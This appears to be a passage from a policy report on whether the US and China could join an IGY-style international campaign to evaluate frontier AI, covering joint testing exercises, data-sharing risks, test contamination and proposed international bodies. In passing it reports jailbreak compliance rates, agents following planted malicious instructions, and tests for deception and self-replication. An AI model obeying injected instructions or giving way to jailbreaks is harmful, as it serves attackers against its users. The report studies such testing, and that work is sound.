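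No fourth exercise seems to have followed. Adan and colleagues looked for one in October 2026 and found none after the July 2025 test. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the plan after Seoul is to agree on further best practices, especially for agents.

### How far the exercises resemble a campaign

The Network most resembles a 
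campaign in how its institutes agree on methods. In the pilot, the institutes compared their methods after getting different scores. By the second exercise, they settled the prompts and software for the cybersecurity tests in advance, and in the third they agreed on a baseline before changing one setting at a time. IGY scientists took several years to reach a comparable stage, though they had to agree on methods across 67 countries.

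Unlike the IGY, the exercises had no fixed observing period. Members timed the pilot for the San Francisco launch and presented the second exercise at the Paris summit. They changed the models and most of the tasks each time, so nobody can use the three sets of results to measure how AI changed between November 2024 and July 2025. Seah and colleagues warn against direct comparison with the previous exercise. The institutes also did not try to cover the whole field. They tested mainly open-weight models, and none of the exercises dealt with biological or chemical weapons.

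The members shared data well among themselves, exchanging code, logs and transcripts, but outsiders got less. Singapore put the multilingual prompts and metrics on a public website, so anyone could run them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2 and probably work out which model had the weaker safeguards. The published results of the agent test identify the models only by letter. A government outside the Network could study the methods and run similar tasks, but it could not check the scores without knowing which models to test.

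## Whether the United States and China would both take part

China is not a member of the Network, and the United States is a member but skipped the last joint exercise, so both would have to do something new to take part in a research campaign on frontier AI. The two governments have agreed several times to talk about AI, most recently in November 2026, but they have not yet measured anything together.

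### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration held no second round. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first substantive commitment to each other on AI, but it required no tests or exchange of data.

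The next agreement came from President Donald Trump's summit with Xi in Washington in September 2026. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the next exchange "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. Both governments also promised a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government explained what would count as an incident or what each would have to tell the other.

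The texts refer to a "next" exchange because officials had already discussed AI a few days earlier, during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A Chinese official in the negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that there had been very little time in September and that the two sides would discuss specific problems in November. The account expected them to discuss common grades of AI risk, including what counts as a severe loss of control, and rules on which incidents to report and how quickly. It argued that incident reports are needed to build up a record of cases, without which nobody can learn how the risks are changing. Of the arguments on either side, this comes closest to a case for pooling data.

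It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that when a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a date on 8 October, the spokesperson referred the question to another department. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as expected. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and officials may have counted that as the exchange. But as of early December, neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or published results from one.

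The Shenzhen meeting produced two loosely worded understandings. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told an interviewer he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined them. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. The second understanding extends the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other forces, but it is no easier to verify.

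Testing has come up only as a plan. Before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Officials could do this by swapping documents, without running any tests. That would still be useful, because the Network's institutes found that most of their early disagreements came from differences in method. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

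### Where scientists already work together

Scientists from the two countries have worked together on AI for much longer than their governments have discussed it. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 found that the number of joint American and Chinese AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and exceeded that of any other pair of countries, although growth had slowed to 2.1% in the latest year. *Wired* later found that in 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7%) at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had authors at institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) the year before. Most such papers are about making AI work better, and individual researchers arrange them without seeking government permission. They show that researchers in the two countries can cooperate, but they are little evidence of whether either government would let its testing institute do so.

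The International Dialogues on AI Safety deal directly with risk. They brought together senior scientists, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, for meetings in Britain, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai between 2023 and 2025. In Beijing, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they called for international research on ways to verify safety claims. The participants speak for themselves, not for their governments, and the meetings produce statements rather than measurements. But red lines are of little use unless someone can test whether a model has crossed them, so the people who signed these statements would be natural allies of a campaign.

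Researchers from both countries took part in a 2025 conference in Singapore that produced a list of shared research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. It argued that rival developers and states have a selfish interest in sharing some safety research, such as methods of measuring risk, much as competing aircraft makers benefit when flying is safe.

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, reviews existing evidence and does not collect its own. It grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025, with 96 experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, in February 2026. China backed the second edition. *Time* reported that the US government had supported the first edition but declined to back the second, though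 American academics still took part as individuals.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows the same split. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to summarize the evidence relevant to policy each year, without recommending policies. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two Americans sit on it anyway, as do two Chinese members. The panel's first report was due at a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026.

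A campaign would give both bodies better evidence, but they would be less suited to organizing it. Neither has laboratories or access to unreleased models, and the US government has avoided close involvement with both, although China has attended more often.

### Each side tests the other's models

China has no single counterpart to the British AI Security Institute. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025, describes itself as China's equivalent. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. A foreign institute could reasonably treat the association as its point of contact, but the association would probably run tests through its members, and requests sent to it might not reach the officials who decide.

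Chinese officials already require tests, mainly of what chatbots say. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must assess it before registering it with the internet regulator. Under the national standard, testers sample at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. Forbidden content includes fraud, violence and anything that would undermine state power or the socialist system. These tests of whether a model obeys content rules would not show whether it could plan a cyberattack.

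Chinese researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of American and Chinese models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones and placed no model in the red. Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, has since tested 50 models from several countries for similar risks. Western institutes test for many of the same risks, so American and Chinese specialists could agree quickly on what to measure.

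On the American side, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in an evaluation published in September 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company.

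The gaps in the DeepSeek results are far too large to be noise, but their presentation gave Beijing an easy reason to dismiss them. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, announced the results as proof of American leadership and a warning against foreign AI. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese government narratives. A model could hardly pass both that test and China's registration test, because China forbids the answers CAISI wants on some political questions.

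The Shanghai laboratory and CAISI both tested DeepSeek and OpenAI models, but they used different tasks, settings and scoring rules, so their results can't be compared directly. A joint test would have to leave out political content. On hacking or biology, the two sides could at least agree on whether a model had completed a task.

The two countries also have unequal access to each other's models. CAISI can download DeepSeek's models and run them on its own computers because the company publishes the weights. Chinese testers cannot do the same with the leading American models, which the companies keep on their own servers and do not officially offer in China. A campaign that gave both sides equal access would therefore require a much larger concession from the United States than from China.

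### The American case

A supporter in Washington could begin by citing Bessent, who told his New York audience that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent also says that people are using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. If so, the United States has good reason to find out what the next Chinese models can do before their release, when CAISI cannot yet download them. American institutes and companies wrote many of the tests now in use, so a common method would probably be largely American. A fixed-length campaign that only published measurements would not create a regulator or bind any company.

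An opponent would not believe the last point. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A regulator would first need a shared scale of danger, so it is reasonable to think that creating one might lead to regulation. In a similar case, governments paid for better seismology because they wanted a treaty on nuclear testing.

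The opponent has another, probably stronger argument. Bessent considers America's lead the best defence against Chinese models. Joint tests of unreleased American models would reveal how large that lead is and where it is narrow, and the testers' elicitation methods might help Chinese companies improve their own models. In return, the United States would learn about models that it can mostly study already. The science agreement between the two countries, renewed in December 2024, covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies. A campaign would therefore need separate permission, and members of Congress would ask for a justification.

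### The Chinese case

China's government has said for years that it wants what a campaign would offer. Asked in November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, a foreign ministry spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles, according to China News Service (2026). The Network looks like one of those circles to Beijing. In a campaign that it helped to plan, China would be an equal of the United States, and results that Chinese scientists had helped to produce would replace American judgments of Chinese models. Chinese testers might also be able to examine the strongest American models properly for the first time. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control, and his government's strong concern about social stability gives it its own reasons to fear a model that escapes control.

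China has reasons to refuse, beginning with US restrictions on computer chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the US would use any finding that a Chinese model is dangerous to justify more restrictions, and any finding that it is weak to discourage foreign customers. Generous token budgets would also be more expensive for China because it is short of chips. Sharing incidents would require China to tell a rival about failures that the Chinese public may not have heard of.

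The two countries would also have to agree on who would be in charge. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and repeated this to reporters after the September summit, as Xinhua's Japanese service (2026) reported. One reporter suggested that the new dialogue followed the narrower American approach and asked whether China was changing its position. According to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026), the spokesperson repeated the commitment to the UN and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the Americans. China has also recently set up its own international AI cooperation organization. The United States voted against the UN's panel and is very unlikely to join a campaign run by the Chinese organization, while China is unlikely to join one run by the Network under its present membership.

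Beijing left the International Geophysical Year (IGY) because Taiwan was invited, and the same dispute could arise over an AI safety campaign. Taiwan's digital ministry opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023, so Taiwan has a plausible claim to a place in any campaign that invites every competent institute.

China currently seems more likely than the United States to accept an invitation in principle, but it is harder to predict how much China would then hand over. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI vital to their competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. A full campaign in 2027 therefore looks unlikely. A small test of one or two published models, as part of the new dialogue, would require much less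 of either side.

### Could scientists convene it instead?

ICSU's successor, the International Science Council, has the members that a joint campaign would need, including the US National Academy of Sciences and the China Association for Science and Technology. It also includes an academy that it describes as located in Taipei, under a formula that ICSU worked out in the early 1980s. That formula resolves the dispute over names that CSAGI could not settle in 1957, and Beijing has accepted it for more than forty years, at least among scientists.

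The council could draw on far fewer resources than CSAGI did. In 1957 national academies could bring in observatories and weather services that governments already owned. Private companies own the strongest AI models, and no academy can make them cooperate, though some companies might volunteer. ABC News reports that OpenAI has called for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators worldwide could share information about threats, but that would be a much smaller step than letting a Chinese institute test an unreleased model.

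A scientific union could start without anyone's permission by testing models whose weights are public, which include most of the leading Chinese models and some American ones. Universities in both countries could run identical copies, and neither side would learn anything secret about the other's products. This would test whether American and Chinese teams can get the same results. But it would leave out the most capable American models, the ones many governments most want to understand. Either government could also stop the work once it attracted attention, because Chinese universities answer to the state and American ones depend on federal grants.

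Cooperation might also start with an American state. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try out cooperation with China before Washington did. Many of the leading AI companies are based there, and the state has signed climate agreements with Chinese authorities. But California does not control export rules or classified testing, so it could help more with methods than with access.

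### A campaign without one of them

The IGY went ahead without mainland China and lost mainly coverage, since its other stations still worked. Losing either country would harm an AI campaign differently. Without China, institutes could still download and test most Chinese models, but they would miss unreleased models and incident reports. Beijing would also have no more reason to believe the results than it has to believe CAISI's. The campaign would still be worth running, because the ten members of the Network cannot yet compare their own results over time. Its organizers should present it only as an improvement in measurement among friendly governments.

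If the United States did not take part, the campaign would depend on the cooperation of American companies. The British institute already tests some of their models before release under voluntary arrangements. If the companies agreed to a common protocol, the campaign could evaluate frontier models without CAISI. If they refused, perhaps under pressure from Washington, the campaign would cover only older or weaker models, and its cost would be hard to justify.

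Starting with fewer countries also carries a political risk. If the Network designed a campaign alone and invited China only after settling the tests, the Chinese government could, with some justification, call it another closed group. The Soviet Union joined the IGY late and still got subjects added to the programme. Chinese scientists would need a similar chance to shape the campaign while its methods were still in draft, even if their government had not yet decided to join.

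## Which AI safety data could be shared, and which could not

Even if the United States and China both joined a campaign, each would hold some data back, as governments did in the IGY. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes four risks that might make a government hesitate. Joint safety research could advance the most capable AI, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. It could help a rival more than the country that shares its work. It could expose secrets outside AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. A partner could also use it to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret means of access) in software that both sides use.

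They rate four areas of work against these risks. Verification means confirming a claim already made about a model or a data centre. A verifier might check a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, while an evaluator with no such claim tries to find out what the training data were. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as those for reporting incidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software.

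| Area | Advances the most capable AI | Helps a rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

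Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verifiers can check only facts that each side has agreed to reveal, and people who write protocols mostly organize common knowledge. But evaluators have to discover something new, and testing for biological or hacking ability takes specialist knowledge that a partner could learn from. The methods that draw out a model's best performance may also improve the product.

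The ratings are judgements by 22 researchers, all at European or North American institutions, and Chinese researchers might order the list differently. Some kinds of verification would put inspectors in data centres, where they could learn what chips a country has and how it guards them. China is short of advanced chips and might consider this information more sensitive than test scores.

A research campaign consists mostly of evaluations, so it falls in the harder half of the list. But some parts of evaluations are much safer to share than others, and Bucknall and colleagues don't think rivals should avoid evaluations altogether. They see little risk in sharing general software for running tests, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, both of which the Network used in its pilot.

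### Scores and safeguards

Scores on ordinary abilities such as programming and reading would be the easiest results to pool, because developers already advertise them and they reveal nothing about weapons. The main objection would come from companies with unreleased models, since competitors could learn from early scores how capable those models are.

Companies would object more strongly to sharing full logs, which contain everything the model wrote, because a competitor could train its own model on that text. Yet the Network's guide tells testers to keep such logs. In the pilot, the institutes needed them to find out why their scores differed, so a campaign that pooled only scores would have trouble explaining disagreements.

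Testing safeguards in many languages is promising for cooperation because no single country has all the necessary speakers. Bucknall and colleagues also think that testing for false or biased content need not expose sensitive knowledge, although a joint test would still have to avoid political questions.

Working jailbreaks are harder to share than pass rates. Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to misusing the model. It suggests sending the details only to the developer or to trusted bodies such as the Network's members. A developer may still object to publishing the pass rates if they show that its model is the weakest.

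### Biology, chemistry and hacking

Biological and chemical tests raise the most serious legal objections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study how AI helps with weapons development, or publish the results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Much of the relevant data, particularly on how states use AI, is also classified.

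Testers often measure how much a model helps with a harmless task, such as growing low-risk bacteria, in place of a similar but dangerous one. Governments could pool those results fairly safely. But someone has to judge how closely the two tasks resemble each other, and the people best able to judge may work for defence agencies and be unable to explain their reasoning to a foreign partner.

Secrecy could also bias the pooled record. Studies that find AI gave no measurable help are fairly safe to publish, but officials have a reason to classify those that find it helped a great deal. If they often did so, anyone relying on the open results would underestimate the danger.

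Hacking tests vary more in how safely they can be shared. The British institute already publishes scores from simulated networks, and a rival learns little from them about Britain's own defences. But estimating the risk to a country's real electricity or banking systems would require detailed knowledge of those systems, which Bucknall and colleagues expect many governments to refuse to give a rival.

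If a model finds a real flaw in widely used software during a test, the testers need to keep it secret until the software's owner has fixed it. An intelligence agency might object even to telling the owner, because it would rather exploit the flaw.

### Methods and model internals

Sharing elicitation methods risks helping a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Researchers found that this instruction greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. A tester who discovers another such method can use it both to measure models better and to improve them. Even a good numerical test of a dangerous ability could help someone build a model with that ability, because they could use it to check whether each change was working.

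The objection is weaker for routine settings such as token budgets and temperature, which institutes need to know to repeat each other's work. It is stronger for custom scaffolds and extra training, which can take a lot of effort to develop. Institutes could share a common basic method and keep their best methods private. Each government would know how far the shared scores understated a model's abilities only if it had also tested that model with its own methods.

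Few developers of closed models would share model internals, meaning the weights and the activity inside a model as it runs. Anyone who copies the weights has the product and can retrain it to remove the safeguards. The leading American companies would object for commercial reasons, and their government would object for security reasons. A campaign could freely study the internals of models whose weights are already public.

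Governments could cooperate on how to protect weights without sharing any. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint standards for secure hardware, and ways for an outsider to confirm that a company has suitable protection without seeing the weights. The United States set a precedent for sharing technology that makes a rival safer in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Standards for protecting weights would also need to be explainable without revealing sensitive details, since these could show an attacker where a company is vulnerable.

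Companies have promised governments some information, with reservations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's policy, under which the company "aims" to tell the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and poses a serious public risk that the company has not reduced. It may include evaluation results, subject to confidentiality and concerns about proprietary information. The reviewers gave this half marks because the wording was vague. The narrow trigger would be as much of a problem for a research campaign, because a baseline needs results from safe models as well as alarming ones.

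### Incident reports

Existing public databases of AI incidents draw on news articles, so they miss whatever companies keep private. *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, has a summary written by an AI model and is classed as a hazard because the event had caused no harm so far. But the event was a deliberate research project in which the model did what its users asked. Anyone estimating how often models misbehave would have to exclude such cases, along with many duplicates and press releases.

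Companies' own records would be far more useful. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among its proposals. It recommends that developers and governments share reports of incidents and near misses, along with defensive lessons, which developers now mostly learn separately. One option is an information-sharing centre, which other industries use to pass warnings between competitors.

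A company's lawyers would worry that a report of a near miss might be used in a lawsuit, and its security staff would worry that it might reveal a weakness they had not yet fixed. A government might not want a rival to learn which of its agencies had suffered an incident. A campaign could avoid some of these problems by collecting only the type, date and severity of each incident. The participants would still have to agree on what counts as an incident and which ones a company must report. Bucknall and colleagues classify such definitions as protocols, the area they rate as least risky.

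### Why publishing a test can spoil it

Publishing an AI test can change the models it is supposed to measure. The IGY's planners did not have this problem, and they wanted as many copies of their data as possible. A magnetic reading from 1957 stays accurate however many people see it, and publishing it does not change the Earth's magnetic field.

Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the internet. If test questions and answers are in that text, the model may simply remember them, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can really solve a share *p* of the questions, and has also memorized the answers to a share *c* of them. Its expected score is

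*S* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*.

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorized 25% of the answers would score 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%. The extra 10 points would not reflect its ability to solve new problems.

Any of this can happen without developers intending it. Some testers put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their published files so that developers can filter the files out or others can check whether a model has seen them. This helps little if somebody copies the questions to another website without the string. ISED points out that a developer can also generate new questions resembling a published test and train on those. Models sometimes look up answers during a test, so the Network's guide recommends disabling internet access unless the task requires it.

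The usual defence is a held-out test. If a model does much better on the published questions than on equally difficult secret ones, contamination is the likely reason. But detecting it takes a lot of secret questions. The margin of error on the difference between the two scores, at 95% confidence, is roughly

1.96 × √(*S*(1 − *S*) ÷ *n* + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*),

where *n* is the number of published questions and *m* the number of secret ones. Imagine a 500-question test whose owner publishes 400 and keeps 100. For the model above, the margin is about 10.6 points, so a real gap of 10 points could pass for chance. If the owner publishes only 250, the margin falls to 8.3 points and the gap is just about visible. ISED also concludes that testers must withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce contamination much, though it leaves the exact amount open.

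Secret test questions also become less trustworthy each time a tester runs them on a closed model, because the model sits on the developer's own servers and the developer can record them. A contract may forbid using the recordings for training, but a Chinese tester would have little means of enforcing it against an American company, and vice versa.

Keeping questions secret has a drawback too, because outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. The Network's institutes found faulty tasks in Intercode, a public hacking test, by reading the transcripts. Fewer people could have found those faults if the tasks had been secret. A country whose models did badly on a secret test would have good reason to suspect the questions.

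### Cryptography in late 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new results that its AI had helped find, neither of which affected any system in use. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the company showed the results to the US government and industry partners before publishing. Computer security researchers ordinarily warn the people affected before they publish.

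Anthropic handled its next discoveries differently. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The dates could help a rival work out how capable the unreleased models were at the time.

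The two companies did publish what defenders needed to know. They said that the weaknesses exist but pose no immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers do not have them. A bank in Shanghai could act on this information as easily as one in New York.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that three companies had told the National Security Agency (NSA) and CAISI of unexpectedly fast progress. The US administration wanted more than restricted publication and asked them to pause the work, which some intelligence officials feared China might steal. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. Sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, with Anthropic holding back since October (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). Anthropic published separate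 cryptography papers on 30 November, so any pause there evidently did not cover all its cryptography research.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Shafi Goldwasser (2026), a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, and that a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser has an interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the facts support her argument. Two competing companies found weaknesses independently, so a third laboratory could probably do so as well. On that view, secrecy provides time, which is useful only if people use it to replace the old systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their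 own in the first half of 2027.

The episode adds a risk to those that Bucknall and colleagues described, which mainly concerned secrets that experts bring to a test, such as knowledge of weapons. Here the model produced the secret, in a branch of mathematics. A campaign might choose mathematics as a safe subject and find a few months later that one government wanted to classify the results. Similarly, instruments from the openly shared IGY programme helped produce a military secret in Operation Argus.

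### Ways to share less than everything

Participants could share only aggregate results, such as an average over many models or tasks. This protects individual models only if there are enough of them. Suppose the two countries each test one model and publish the average score *M*. A country whose own model scored *a* can work out the other's score as

*b* = 2*M* − *a*.

If two models average 55%, a developer whose own model scored 70% can work out that the other scored 40%. An average over ten models from several countries hides individual scores better, but it also hides the one dangerous model that everyone most needs to know about. Broad grades such as low, medium and high would reveal that model without giving its exact score. Outsiders can't check the marking behind either averages or grades.

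A trusted host could keep a held-out test and run it for everyone. Question writers would send the host their questions, developers would give it access to their models, and it would return only scores. ISED thinks impartial third parties, including the Network's institutes, are well suited to this. China is unlikely to regard the Network as impartial, because it includes the United States but not China. It might accept a host in another country if Chinese experts wrote half the questions and some of them could watch the test. The host could still make mistakes, and if it ran every test alone, there would be no other results to compare with its own. For closed models, the host would also need its own copy of the weights, or the developers would see the questions.

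Secure computing environments reduce the need to trust the host. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, where even the computer's owner cannot read the data. The developer sends in an encrypted model, and the tester sends in encrypted questions. The hardware issues a signed record of which program is running, so both sides can confirm that it is the one they agreed on. The program then runs the test and releases only the score, without revealing the questions to the developer or the weights to the tester.

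Bucknall and colleagues cite early demonstrations that such environments can keep test data private, but rival governments would need more than a demonstration before accepting such an arrangement for their best models. Both governments would have to trust the maker of the chip, which for most advanced processors is an American company. They would also have to check the shared software for backdoors, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people to find flaws in it. If only the score leaves the sealed area, scientists also cannot read the transcripts to look for faulty tasks.

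Governments have previously accepted instruments that were limited in what they could record. Under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, aircraft could carry only approved sensors with a set resolution, and the observed country could inspect the plane first or supply its own plane. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the hosts had to make sure that the visitors' equipment recorded only what both sides had agreed to. Both arrangements worked because everyone knew in advance what the instruments would record. An AI test is less predictable, since a model may produce something its testers did not expect.

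Tiered access is the simplest method, and institutions already use it. ISED suggests one level of detail for the public, another for trusted bodies such as governments, and a third for developers, who need to know exactly what went wrong. For dangerous datasets, the public could still learn how the testers made and checked the questions, and see a few harmless examples. Companies also tier access to their products. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

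In a campaign between rivals, it is hard to decide who belongs in the trusted tier. If Chinese testers have only public access, they get little beyond what is in published papers. If they have the same access as British testers, American officials will want to remove the most sensitive data first. As officials move more data into a higher tier, the campaign has less to pool.

The NSA is considering rules that could prevent scientists from deciding for themselves which findings to share. According to Reuters, it may require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and demand to see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply. If they covered a campaign, an American tester who found an important result would have to tell the NSA before telling foreign colleagues, and might then be unable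 to tell them.

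## What an 18-month AI measurement campaign would need

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI campaign like the IGY. Since 2023, however, researchers have designed several international bodies that would jointly test AI models or study their safety. Nearly all would be permanent, but their designers faced some of the same problems, such as who pays and how outsiders get access to company models.

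### Designs for permanent bodies

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes the closest design to a measurement campaign, a consortium of AI developers and independent testers. The paper lists six outside organizations that tested for large-scale risks. Three worked on deception by models, and none gave concentration of power as a subject. At the time, developers could also choose their own testers, who might lose future work by reporting bad news.

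Under the proposal, a developer would apply to the consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would assign the tests to accredited organizations, perhaps at fixed prices, so that testers would have less reason to please the developer. If a tester found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would warn the others and coordinate a response, which might include a pause in training. The consortium would also write standards and advise regulators.

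Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle how the consortium would be funded. Fees from developers would make it depend on the companies it tested, and a government funder could threaten to withdraw its money. They suggested that the consortium might have to start small, with a few willing testers and at least one major developer. Three years later, no organization seems to perform all these functions. The Network has written guidance on methods, but it doesn't assign tests or accredit testers.

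*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) described four possible institutions. A commission would establish what experts agree on, and a governance organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A collaborative would develop or acquire advanced AI and share it with countries that lacked it. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the computing power and models they needed to study AI safety. Only the commission has come close to existing, since the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel do much of what it would have done.

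Ho and colleagues based the AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER, the international fusion project. They worried that it would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see how engineers build the models. A campaign would also draw them away, but only for eighteen months.

"A CERN for AI" has since become a popular proposal. According to Chatham House, such a laboratory could produce tests and auditing tools that companies have little commercial reason to make. It might also get access to several companies' models and compare them. At CERN each member state has one vote, however much it pays, which limits the power of the largest contributors. But a new laboratory would need data centres and scarce chips, and it would still depend on companies for information about the strongest models.

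Nobody has built a CERN for AI, and in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) thinks one is unlikely to work. CERN came out of unusual historical conditions and suits particle physics, whereas AI researchers work in many places. Frazier, who also worked on the consortium proposal, prefers a panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose experts would meet at fixed intervals to review the evidence. A panel would be cheaper and easier to start, but it would face the same shortage of comparable results as existing reviews.

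Some designs go much further. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose allowing only one international institution to develop advanced AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes how a group of "bridge powers" could pool data and training to reach the frontier themselves. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of AI institutes would oversee audits of large models and could halt their development.

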